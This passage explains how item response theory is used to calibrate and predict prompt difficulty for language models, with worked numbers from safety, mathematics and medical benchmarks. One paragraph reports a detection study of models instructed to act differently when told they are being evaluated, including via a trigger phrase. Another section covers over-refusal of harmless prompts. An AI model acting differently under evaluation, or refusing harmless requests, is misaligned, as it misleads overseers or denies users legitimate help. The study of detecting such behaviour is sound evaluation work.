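A difficulty value such as b = 2 has meaning only relative to a chosen origin and unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and so every prediction. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. These versions fit the data equally well, so the researcher has to choose the scale, usually by giving the calibration models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A difficulty of 2 then means that a model two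 standard deviations above the average of those models would succeed half the time.

Suppose a developer repeats the calibration a year later with models that are one unit stronger on average and equally spread out. The same prompt now gets a difficulty of 1, although it has not changed. Difficulties from separate calibrations are comparable only if some of the same items or models appear in both to link the scales. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, calibrated the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, one at a time, and they warn against comparing abilities between subjects. Discriminations can also differ in scale. Their formula multiplies a by 1.702, an old convention, so a discrimination they list as 1 would be about 1.7 under the formula above.

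### How the estimation works

Estimating difficulties would be easy if the abilities were known, and the reverse is also true. Marginal maximum likelihood, the standard method, gets around this by leaving individual abilities out at first. It treats each model's ability as a random draw from a distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over all the abilities the model might have. For one model's row of answers, the likelihood is

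L = ∫ ∏ P^x (1 − P)^(1 − x) φ(θ) dθ

The product runs over the items, x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and φ(θ) is the assumed distribution of abilities. The software looks for the values of a and b that maximise the likelihood of all the rows together. It usually uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) names as the typical choice. Starting from provisional values of a and b, the algorithm calculates how probable each ability is for each model. It then refits every item's curve to those probabilities and repeats both steps until the values settle. Afterwards, the researcher estimates each model's ability, holding the item parameters fixed.

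Multiplying the probabilities is valid only under local independence, which means that once a model's ability is known, its success on one item doesn't change the probability that it succeeds on another. Two questions about the same passage violate this assumption if a model that misreads the passage fails both, because the calculation then counts one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

The formulas also assume that a single ability is enough to describe a model. Takayama and Shimizu checked this subject by subject, using results from about 6,500 models. In high school psychology, the largest underlying component accounted for 64% of the variation among the items and was almost 13 times as large as the next. In abstract algebra, the largest component accounted for only 26% and was 1.7 times as large as the next, so a single number describes a model's ability in that subject poorly. In high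 school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had a discrimination of zero, meaning that strong and weak models did equally well on them, perhaps because most models were guessing. These items have no meaningful difficulty, because there is no level of ability at which models go from failing to succeeding.

### Difficulty on safety tests

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks. They gave 5,255 prompts to up to 192 models and scored each answer 1 or 0 with the benchmark's own judge. After dropping prompts on which every model got the same score, they fitted each benchmark separately, so each model received eight ability estimates, one per benchmark.

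They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many measurements. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities of 134 models with complete scores, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The evidence is weaker for a third factor than for a second, because one method of choosing the number of factors favoured two, as did one criterion in a separate analysis of the individual items. The researchers treat only "at least two" as settled, which is enough to rule out a single scale of safety.

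In these results, an item's difficulty can have little to do with how much reasoning it requires. On TruthfulQA, a difficult item is one on which most models give a false answer. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain harmful requests and score a refusal as 1, so a difficult item is one that only the strictest models refuse. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful and scores an answer as 1, so a difficult item is one that most models refuse. Models with high ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

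The same reversal could happen with prompt D, the medical question. D will be easy for a cautious model if the benchmark gives a 1 for advising the user to see a doctor, but the same model may fail every time if the 1 is for stating the correct dose. Readers therefore need the scoring rule to interpret a difficulty estimate.

The judge also affects how stable the scores are. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models again, the scores changed on a median of 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer, where a trained classifier does the scoring. They changed on 25% in TruthfulQA, where answers are scored by their similarity to reference answers. The main calibration used one answer per model and prompt, so on TruthfulQA some of what looks like a property of the item is probably scoring noise.

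### Discriminations that do not last

A set of 192 models is large for AI research but small for psychometrics. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026), a study of human testing, simulates tests of 20 or 30 items and treats 500 people as a demanding but realistic minimum. AI benchmarks instead have thousands of items and perhaps a few dozen models.

With so few models, an item can separate strong from weak ones perfectly by luck. If all the models above a certain ability pass and all those below it fail, a steeper curve always fits better, and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by splitting the models into two halves at random and fitting each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. On average over ten such splits, these items kept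 only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

The remedy is regularization, which penalizes extreme values. The researchers added prior distributions for the discriminations and the intercepts (−ab in the formula above), and retention rose to 68% and 76%. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the prior lowers the highest estimates in the first half and so leaves less room for them to drop. Even after regularization, a developer who selects the sharpest items can expect them to be a quarter to a third less sharp on other models.

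The Rasch model avoids the problem by giving every item the same discrimination. Whether that is too crude depends partly on the statistical test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the two models using AIC and BIC, which both reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, BIC more heavily. The two-parameter model had the better AIC on all eight benchmarks, but Rasch had the better BIC on seven. Sun and colleagues found that Rasch also had the better BIC on 21 of 25 other benchmarks. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that the two-parameter model did better on both criteria on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. But the abilities from the two fits had a correlation of 0.995, so the choice hardly affected the ranking of the test-takers. The choice matters more for selecting prompts. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination estimate for each item, but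 these are its least stable estimates, so Rasch difficulties are safer to use with a few dozen models.

### Implausible answers and faulty keys

A calibrated set of items can be used to check whether a model's pattern of passes and failures is plausible. For example, a model of ability 0 has a 0.88 chance of passing an item with b = −2 and a 0.12 chance of passing one with b = 2, if both items have a = 1. The chance that it passes the easy item and fails the hard one is 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.78, and the chance of the opposite result is 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.014. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second is 55 times less likely.

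Person-fit statistics extend this comparison to a whole test. The most common, l_z, is the log-probability of the observed answers at the model's estimated ability, minus its expected value at that ability, divided by its standard deviation. A strongly negative result means the model failed items it should have passed and passed items it should have failed. In human testing, this can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

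To test l_z, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction applied to every prompt in some runs, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest in others, and only when a trigger phrase appeared in the rest. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, l_z caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of the runs with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. A uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with higher ability, so its pattern of answers is plausible. Comparing its ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs, but this requires an estimate that the developer trusts. The experiment had about 30 runs of each kind, and none of the models was trained to evade detection.

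The same table of answers can expose bad items. If an item's discrimination is negative, stronger models do worse on it. With b = 2 and a = −1, a model of ability 1 succeeds 73% of the time and a model of ability 3 only 27%. An obvious explanation is a mistake in the answer key, since better models less often give the wrong answer that the key lists as correct. If the key to prompt B contained a typo, B would look extremely hard, and GRPO would reward the model whenever it gave the matching wrong answer.

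Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this idea to search for errors in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. They fitted each item twice, once with a curve that approaches 1 for very strong models and once with a curve that approaches 0, and ranked the items by how much better the second curve fitted. Among the top 200, excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong answer key. Sorting items by lowest discrimination in an ordinary two-parameter fit is simpler and did almost as well in the top 100 (95% precision against 98%), but its precision fell to 72.5% in the top 200. In one of the errors, the benchmark's preferred answer about business etiquette in Japan included the false claim that women are expected to lead meetings.

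These precision figures may be somewhat too high. GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong, based on the verdicts of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will disagree with a correct key, and the same misconception will then count as evidence that the key is wrong. An expert should therefore check the flagged items before anyone changes them. The second curve fitted better for 874 items, about 4% of the total, which is a manageable number for people to review.

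### Too few models, and too much alike

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, doubt that AI benchmarks provide suitable data for these methods. Benchmarks have few test-takers and very many items, and the test-takers' abilities are often skewed or clustered, whereas the standard methods assume a bell curve. They took realistic item parameters and abilities from six benchmarks, simulated answers from these known values, and tested four estimation tools in 18,000 conditions.

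No tool was reliable in every setting. Classical estimators, such as marginal maximum likelihood, could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Faster tools could handle these benchmarks but could give unreliable item properties and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities were far from a bell curve. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found poor estimates of item parameters with 30 test-takers. He says they recommend generating artificial answers from the fitted parameters, repeating the calibration on those answers, and checking how closely the new estimates match the original ones.

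One of the four tools was a neural estimator of the same kind as PSN-IRT, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced. PSN-IRT uses one neural network to estimate each model's ability and another to estimate each item's difficulty, discrimination, floor and ceiling. The paper trained it on answers from only 12 models to 41,871 items. It predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 72% for the best conventional method. Its model rankings were also more stable, with a rank correlation of 1.00 between two halves of the test data, compared with 0.97, but with 12 models this difference amounts to one pair changing places.

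Neither result shows that the item properties are right. The system estimates four numbers for each item from only 12 right-or-wrong answers, one per model. When Zhou and colleagues retrained it on random subsets of the items, the difficulties correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with those from the full set. But the subsets used the same 12 models, so the test could not measure how much the estimates would change with 12 different models.

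Sun and colleagues found a more encouraging result for small sets of models. They also used 12 models for most of their benchmarks, but chose them to cover a wide range of ability, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. They sampled between 4 and 32 answers to each prompt and estimated only a Rasch difficulty, with a fixed allowance for guessing on multiple-choice tests. When they left out one model at a time, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. This is a mild test, because 11 of the 12 models stay the same. In a harder test, Bulut simulated leaderboards with roughly 27 to 54 test-takers and recovered the true Rasch difficulties with a correlation of 0.96. However, his simulated data obeyed the assumptions of the fit, which real data may not. Together with the split-half results, these studies suggest that a few dozen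 varied models can put items in roughly the right order of difficulty, but cannot measure each item's discrimination reliably.

Collecting more answers from the same models only partly substitutes for adding more models. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the typical error in an item's estimated parameters shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of different models, so halving the error required four times as many models. Repeated answers make the estimate of each model's success rate more precise, but they do not show how other models would perform.

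The hardest prompts are also difficult to calibrate because only the strongest models can distinguish between them. On an item with b = 3 and a = 1, a model of ability −2 fails more than 99% of the time, and it would do about the same if b were 5. A set of 100 models may therefore contain just five or ten that provide much information about the prompts a leading developer cares about. If every model fails an item, the data can only show that it is very hard. Across 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, 27 of the 500 tasks were never solved.

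Many models are also closely related, because companies release several sizes and versions of a model and other developers adapt them further. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 came from Alibaba, and two other entries in their list seemed to be the same model under different names. A formula from survey sampling, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives a rough estimate of how much this reduces the effective sample size. If models come in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of models divided by 1 + ρ(n − 1). For 100 models in ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 100 models provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by selecting models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation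 of 0.8 or more.

Agents also make it harder to count test-takers. A coding agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and lets it retry. The test-taker is the combination, so two runs of the same model in different scaffolds are related test-takers. Bulut attributed 81% of the variance in ability to the model and 14% to the scaffold, using the part of SWE-bench Verified where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects. These shares are imprecise because that part included only ten models and ten scaffolds.

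Calibrating with related models can also distort the difficulty estimates themselves. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) calibrated MMLU questions first with OpenAI models alone and then with a growing variety of others. With only the OpenAI models, many questions came out as either very easy or very hard. Adding other models spread the difficulties more evenly. When related models all make the same mistake, a shared blind spot can't be distinguished from a hard question, so the fit assigns the question a high difficulty. This is a serious flaw in a general-purpose difficulty scale, but it may matter less to a developer who only wants to predict how the next model in its own family will do, since that model may well have the same blind spot.

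### When calibration is worth the cost

The main benefit of calibration over a success rate is that the results apply to other models. If prompt B has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, and a new model's answers to other items put its ability at 2.5, the model's predicted success rate on B is 0.62, even though it was never tested on B. A developer can also compare models that answered different sets of prompts, which can't be done with averages, and can use the item parameters to build shorter tests. Calibration takes little work when other people have already collected the answers, as with leaderboards that publish item-level results.

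If the developer only wants to choose training prompts for one model, calibration is rarely worth the effort. Calibrating 1,000 prompts with eight answers from each of 12 models requires 96,000 answers. Sampling 16 answers per prompt from the one model requires only 16,000 and directly measures how hard each prompt is for that model. It also captures the model's peculiarities, such as failing just one of several nearly identical prompts, which can't be predicted from its general ability.

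The case is weaker still for prompts without an answer key. A doctor would have to judge at least 30 answers to calibrate prompt D with 30 models, but only ten to get a rough success rate for one model. An automatic judge could grade the answers instead, but its mistakes would distort the estimated difficulty just as a rater's would.

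## Predicting difficulty before anyone has answered

A new prompt has no answers yet, so a developer cannot count successes or run a calibration. The developer can predict difficulty from the prompt itself instead of collecting answers, and researchers have tried four kinds of predictor.

| Predictor | Input | Training target | Output | Whose difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | The prompt's text | Right and wrong answers from many models | A Rasch difficulty | Models in general |
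| Activation probe | One model's internal state after reading the prompt | That model's success rate, or the difficulty for people | A success rate or a difficulty | That model's, or people's |
| Language model as difficulty rater | The prompt, usually with the correct answer | None | A label, a percentile or a choice between two prompts | People's |
| Simulated students | The prompt and a description of a student | None | Right and wrong answers | People's |

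Most studies of these predictors report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictor puts the prompts in the right order of difficulty and about 0 if its order is random. Some report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### From the text to a calibrated difficulty

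Amortized calibration does the work of calibration once and reuses the result for all later questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, using answers from 172 models to questions in 22 datasets. They used the language model Llama-3-8B to turn each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. They put a short description of the dataset before each question so that a single predictor could work for all 22 datasets.

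Truong and colleagues replaced the difficulty b in the Rasch formula, σ(θ − b), with w·e, a weighted sum of the numbers in the question's embedding e, and fitted the weights w to the table of right and wrong answers. This method, called amortized calibration, estimates one set of weights for all questions, whereas ordinary calibration estimates a separate b for each of the 217,268 questions. The same weights can then be used to estimate the difficulty of any new question from its embedding.

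With these predicted difficulties, the Rasch model distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as it did after ordinary calibration, which had an average AUC of 0.83 on held-out answers. The AUC tests the difficulties only indirectly because it also depends on knowing which models are strong. Even a predictor that gave every question the same difficulty would score above 0.5. Comparing predicted and calibrated difficulties on new questions would be a more direct test. The baselines use average scores rather than features of the text, so they do not show how well an easily computed measure such as length would do.

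Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it more the closer the predicted difficulty came to the request. On test requests, the average gap between the two was 0.15. But the same predictor supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so the small gap shows that the generator learned to write questions with the right predicted difficulty, not that the questions would be that hard for real models.

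Other researchers have tried to predict from a question's text how hard people will find it, with results that vary greatly between exams. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) describes a 2024 competition in which 17 teams predicted the difficulty of retired questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The winning system had a rank correlation of 0.25, and its typical error was only slightly smaller than if it had predicted the average difficulty for every question. Xiong and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.228 on the same test questions using little more than the length of the question and its options, the number of options, and whether there was an image. One likely reason for these low figures is that the exam's writing guidelines forbid padding, convoluted wording and accidental clues, which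 removes many of the surface features that might otherwise reveal a hard question.

### Reading a model's activations before it answers

As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to make a prediction. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) applied probes to the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. The model therefore only has to process the prompt once for each prediction, without generating any answers.

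Their main comparison used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students. Each problem was labelled with its difficulty for people, estimated from students' competition results using item response theory, and with the model's own success rate. The researchers estimated the success rate from 50 answers per problem for two small Qwen2.5-Math models and from five for the larger GPT-OSS-20B. They ran GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it writes to itself before answering. For each label, they trained a separate probe on 640 problems, used another 160 to choose the best layer and position, and tested the probe on 2,975.

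Two simple baselines served as comparisons for the probes. One used only the number of words in the problem, and the other used word frequencies, with more weight on rare words. The table shows rank correlations with the true labels.

| Label and predictor | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS, low effort | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
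| Human difficulty: word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model's success: probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success: word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model's success: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probes predicted human difficulty much better (0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success (0.40 to 0.64), although the problems and the activations were the same. Noisy labels can't explain the whole gap, because 50 answers per problem give a standard error of at most 0.07 and the Qwen probes still reached only 0.64. Vocabulary explains much of the success with human difficulty. Word frequencies alone reached 0.72 or more, presumably because harder problems use the terms of more advanced topics. The activations helped more in predicting the model's own success,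 where the probes beat word frequencies by 0.15 to 0.19.

As reasoning effort rose from low to high, the probe's correlation with the model's own success fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the signal harder to extract from the activations, which is plausible because the probe is applied before the model writes the thousands of words that follow. But the correlation for word frequencies, which don't depend on the activations, fell by an even larger proportion, from 0.42 to 0.25. Some of the decline must therefore come from the labels. With only five answers per problem, a model that solves most problems will score five out of five on many of them, and no predictor can rank problems with the same score.

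As reasoning effort increased, the problems that were hard for the model also overlapped less with those that are hard for people. The correlation between the probe's predictions of model difficulty and the human labels fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. At every level of effort, the probe predicted where the model's most common answer would be wrong better than the human labels did. Students' results will therefore become a worse guide for choosing training problems as the model's reasoning improves. The model still wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

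Probes can do better at predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the most common of five answers will be right. On three other sets of mathematics problems, a probe predicted this outcome for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for length. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's average AUC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. But when the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a single answer, length had an AUC of 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68, so length is worth checking before building anything more elaborate.

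Even imperfect predictions can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to send each problem to one of five model configurations, choosing the one with the highest predicted chance of success minus a penalty for cost. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort at about 70% lower cost.

Training a probe is a larger expense. The 800 problems used for training and selection required 40,000 scored answers from each Qwen model. An answer key makes this cheap for mathematics, but with prompts like D, even five answers to each of 800 prompts would mean 4,000 verdicts from a doctor. The developer also needs access to the model's activations, which companies do not usually provide for their closed models. Finally, Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics also works on code, so a developer should not assume that it carries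 over to a new kind of prompt. (An earlier probe study, from 2025, followed the signal during reinforcement learning.)

### Asking a language model for a rating

A language model can also rate a question's difficulty without any training for the task. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, tried this with 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test. The questions carried the labels easy, medium and hard. They compared the models' labels with these using the quadratic weighted kappa:

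κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The weights grow with the square of the distance between labels, so calling a hard question easy counts four times as much as calling it medium. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. On the 217 test questions, the results were:

| Method | Training on labelled questions | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ConvBERT, a small language model | Yes | 0.625 |
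| GPT-4.1, temperature 0 | No | 0.578 |
| Linear classifier using features of the text | Yes | 0.549 |
| GPT-4.1, temperature 1 | No | 0.447 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 0.197 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as a conventional classifier trained on more than a thousand labelled questions, which makes it useful when no labels exist. But its performance was sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered its score by 0.13. A developer who already has a thousand labels can train a much smaller model and get at least as good a result.

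The stronger GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. It labelled 92% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones "easy", and fewer than 5% of the hard ones "hard". GPT-5's kappa fell from 0.410 with minimal reasoning to 0.198 at its default setting, which allows more reasoning, and at that setting it never used the label "hard". Both models' labels seem to reflect how easy the questions were for the models themselves.

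Much of the problem is where the models set the cutoff between easy and hard. At default settings, GPT-5 had a far lower kappa than GPT-4.1 but ranked the questions nearly as well (rank correlation 0.457 against 0.503). Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, found a similar pattern with newer models. They asked for each question's difficulty percentile, which should average roughly 50. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19 over 201 USMLE questions and never went above 68. Claude Opus 5 also rated too low, averaging 25, but it had the best rank correlations of the 12 models, 0.443 on the USMLE and 0.488 on an exam for physician assistants.

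These results are notable for a method without training, given that a score of 0.25 won the 2024 competition. Xiong and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 study several hundred questions with known difficulties and write a guide to what separates the easy ones from the hard ones. With the guide, its kappa rose from 0.196 to 0.326 on one exam and from 0.162 to 0.245 on the other, but its rank correlations did not improve, so the guide corrected the scale of the ratings more than their order. A developer could probably get a similar correction by having the model rate some questions of known difficulty and seeing which ratings they receive.

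How well models rank questions by difficulty depends heavily on the exam. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more than 20 models rate questions from four exams. The average rank correlation with students' results was only 0.28, and it ranged from 0.13 on the USMLE to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. GPT-4o reached 0.55 on SAT mathematics, but when Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, asked it what percentage of pupils would solve problems from a US national school assessment, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.15. It's hard to say whether the questions or the prompts were responsible, since both differed, but a good result on one test is weak evidence about another.

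Averaging the ratings of several models offers limited help. Li and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another more than with the students, so they probably share many errors. The ratings also predicted the models' own mistakes hardly better than chance. A model's difficulty ratings are therefore an unreliable way to predict what it will get wrong, even though a probe may find useful information in its activations.

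Models predict difficulty better by comparing questions than by rating them. In their study of judges and examinees, Xiong and colleagues asked a model which of two questions was harder, once in each order. They combined the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that question i beats question j is σ(dᵢ − dⱼ). This has the same form as the Rasch model, with a second question in place of the test-taker. For Gemma 4 31B, the best of six judges, comparisons raised the rank correlation from 0.349 to 0.424 on the USMLE and from 0.411 to 0.439 on the physician assistant exam.

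With ten to fifteen comparisons per question, most judges reached about 95% of the correlation they reached with 40. Poor judges remained poor with more comparisons. On the physician assistant exam, Gemma 3 27B's correlation was 0.056 with five comparisons per question and 0.062 with 40. When Xiong and colleagues added Gemma 4's comparisons to a simple baseline of question length and similar features, the correlation on new questions rose from 0.228 to 0.425 on the USMLE and from 0.100 to 0.450 on the physician assistant exam.

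### Simulated students

A developer can estimate difficulty by prompting a model to answer as a student and counting the failures, instead of asking it how many students would fail. Acquaye and colleagues simulated classes of 300 students for 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Each prompt gave the student's school grade and one of four skill levels, from "below basic" to "advanced", in roughly the proportions found in the national assessment. They used the share of simulated students who answered correctly as the predicted success rate, and fitted a Rasch model to the same answers to estimate each question's difficulty.

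The best combination of models reached correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 with real pupils' success rates in grades 4, 8 and 12, compared with 0.36, −0.04 and 0.30 for a low-compute baseline that used word embeddings. The combination's figures are probably a little high, because Acquaye and colleagues built it from the models that had performed best in the same study. Small changes to the prompt also affected the correlations. In a simulated class of 50, giving the pupils varied first names raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72, but nobody has established why.

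Models that were better at mathematics tended to be worse at imitating pupils. Gemma-2-9B solved 72% of the questions when it answered as itself, and its simulated classes had correlations of 0.69, 0.61 and 0.74. Qwen2.5-32B solved 93%, but its grade 12 correlation was only 0.51. A capable model often gives the right answer even when told to act as a struggling pupil, and if every simulated pupil solves a question, their answers don't show how difficult it is.

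The simulated pupils' most popular wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only about 31% to 47% of questions. A random choice among three wrong options would match 33% of the time, so the worst models did no better than chance. The method can estimate how many pupils will answer a question incorrectly, but it is poor at predicting what they will misunderstand.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, tried to produce more realistic mistakes by telling the model exactly what each student could not do. They used 15 fraction problems that 536 real students had answered. When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated 536 students without any description of them, it produced only five patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 267 among the real students, and 64% of the simulated students had a perfect score.

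The researchers then gave each simulated student a profile that stated which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, the student had mastered. With profiles drawn at random from the 32 possible, the rank correlation between estimated and real difficulties rose from 0.24 to 0.86 for Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode. It reached 0.90 when the profiles occurred in the same proportions as among the real students. Zhou and colleagues estimated those proportions from the real students' answers to the same 15 problems. A developer with new problems would not have such answers, so 0.86 is the more relevant figure.

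With these profiles, the capable Gemini models did better than most of the weaker ones, the opposite of what Acquaye and colleagues found. A strong model may be better at working out what follows from a missing skill than at guessing what "below basic" means. The evidence is limited to 15 problems on one narrow topic. Listing separate skills would also be much harder for prompt D than for subtracting fractions.

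An option that takes less computing is to let models answer as themselves and record the probability they give to the correct option. On the two medical exams, Xiong and colleagues found that this probability predicted human difficulty better than whether the model was right, with correlations of 0.327 against 0.270 on one exam and 0.386 against 0.269 on the other. Adding such signals to the pairwise comparisons improved the predictions by only 0.02 to 0.03, which could be chance. If a developer already has good comparisons, simulated examinees may not be worth the extra computing.

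### An exam question's difficulty is not a rater's error

All four methods predict solving difficulty, for models or for people. A developer who wants to know where raters will make mistakes needs an estimate of judging difficulty. Prompt B, the competition problem, may be hard for most students to solve but easy to judge with the answer key. Prompt D, the medical question, may be hard for a layperson to judge even if medical students can answer it easily.

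Exam difficulty may help predict a rater's errors when the rater has no key and has to work out the answer, but exam results alone cannot show how much. In their study of what makes medical questions difficult, Xiong and colleagues describe a hard question about a drunk, barely responsive patient. Her condition suggests a breathing tube, but her gag reflex is intact and the correct choice is to give fluids. A rater judging a model's answer could be misled by the same detail as the students.

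Difficulty depends on the model's answer as well as the prompt. Suppose that half of a model's answers to prompt D are obviously wrong, and a layperson misjudges 5% of them. The other half recommend a plausible but wrong dose, and the layperson misjudges 60%. A predictor that sees only the prompt has to give both kinds of answer the same value, at best the average of about 33%. To do better, it would need to see the answer and be trained to predict raters' verdicts that someone has checked. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) takes a step in this direction by using item response theory to estimate the ability of the grading model and the difficulty of each answer it grades.

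## Measuring how hard a prompt is for human raters to judge

A developer can measure judging difficulty directly by asking several people to rate the same answers. Suppose three laypeople, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each accept or reject ten answers to prompt D, the medical question. A doctor then finds that four of the answers are good and six are bad.

| Answers | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Doctor's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
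| 1 to 4 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Good |
| 5 and 6 | Accept | Reject | Reject | Bad |
| 7 and 8 | Reject | Accept | Reject | Bad |
| 9 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Bad |
| 10 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Bad |

Judging difficulty is easy to calculate with the doctor's column. Cleo judges all ten answers correctly, while Ana and Ben each judge seven correctly. Answer 10 is the hardest to judge, because two of the three raters get it wrong. But developers can rarely afford a doctor's verdict on every answer, so they often try to estimate judging difficulty from the raters' columns alone.

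### Why agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. Ana and Ben agree on six of the ten answers, and each agrees with Cleo on seven. If Ana and Ben had both mistaken the same five bad answers (5 to 8 and 10) for good ones, they would have agreed on all ten answers but been right about only five. A developer without the doctor's column might then conclude that the answers were easy to judge.

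Agreement also rises when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two raters who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. The kappa statistic corrects for chance agreement, but it still compares the raters with each other and not with the truth.

The same problem affects comparisons between automatic evaluators and human labels. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested four evaluators on whether AI agents had followed a policy. Their weighted agreement with the human labels was between 0.595 and 0.672, while a rule that marks every case as compliant scored 0.688. The human annotators also found policy compliance hard to judge, so mistakes in the labels may explain part of this result. An automatic judge of whether the agent had completed its task correctly had a false-pass rate of 39.9% and a false-fail rate of 1.8%. A single agreement figure does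 not show this difference, which matters to a developer worried about accepting bad answers.

### Estimating error rates without the truth

*Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates both kinds of error from the raters' verdicts alone. Its method gives each rater a confusion matrix, which lists the chance of each verdict for each true class of answer. With two verdicts, the matrix needs only two numbers, the chance of accepting a good answer and the chance of accepting a bad one. With K grades it needs K(K − 1), as *AGORA* (2026) notes, which is 20 on a five-point scale.

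*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a method that alternates between two steps. One step calculates the raters' error rates from the current estimate of which answers are good. The other uses those error rates to update the probability that each answer is good.

The majority vote is a convenient starting point. In the table above, the majority accepts answers 1 to 4 and answer 10. If these five are provisionally good, the raters' records are as follows:

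| Rater | Accepts good answers | Accepts bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ben | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Cleo | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

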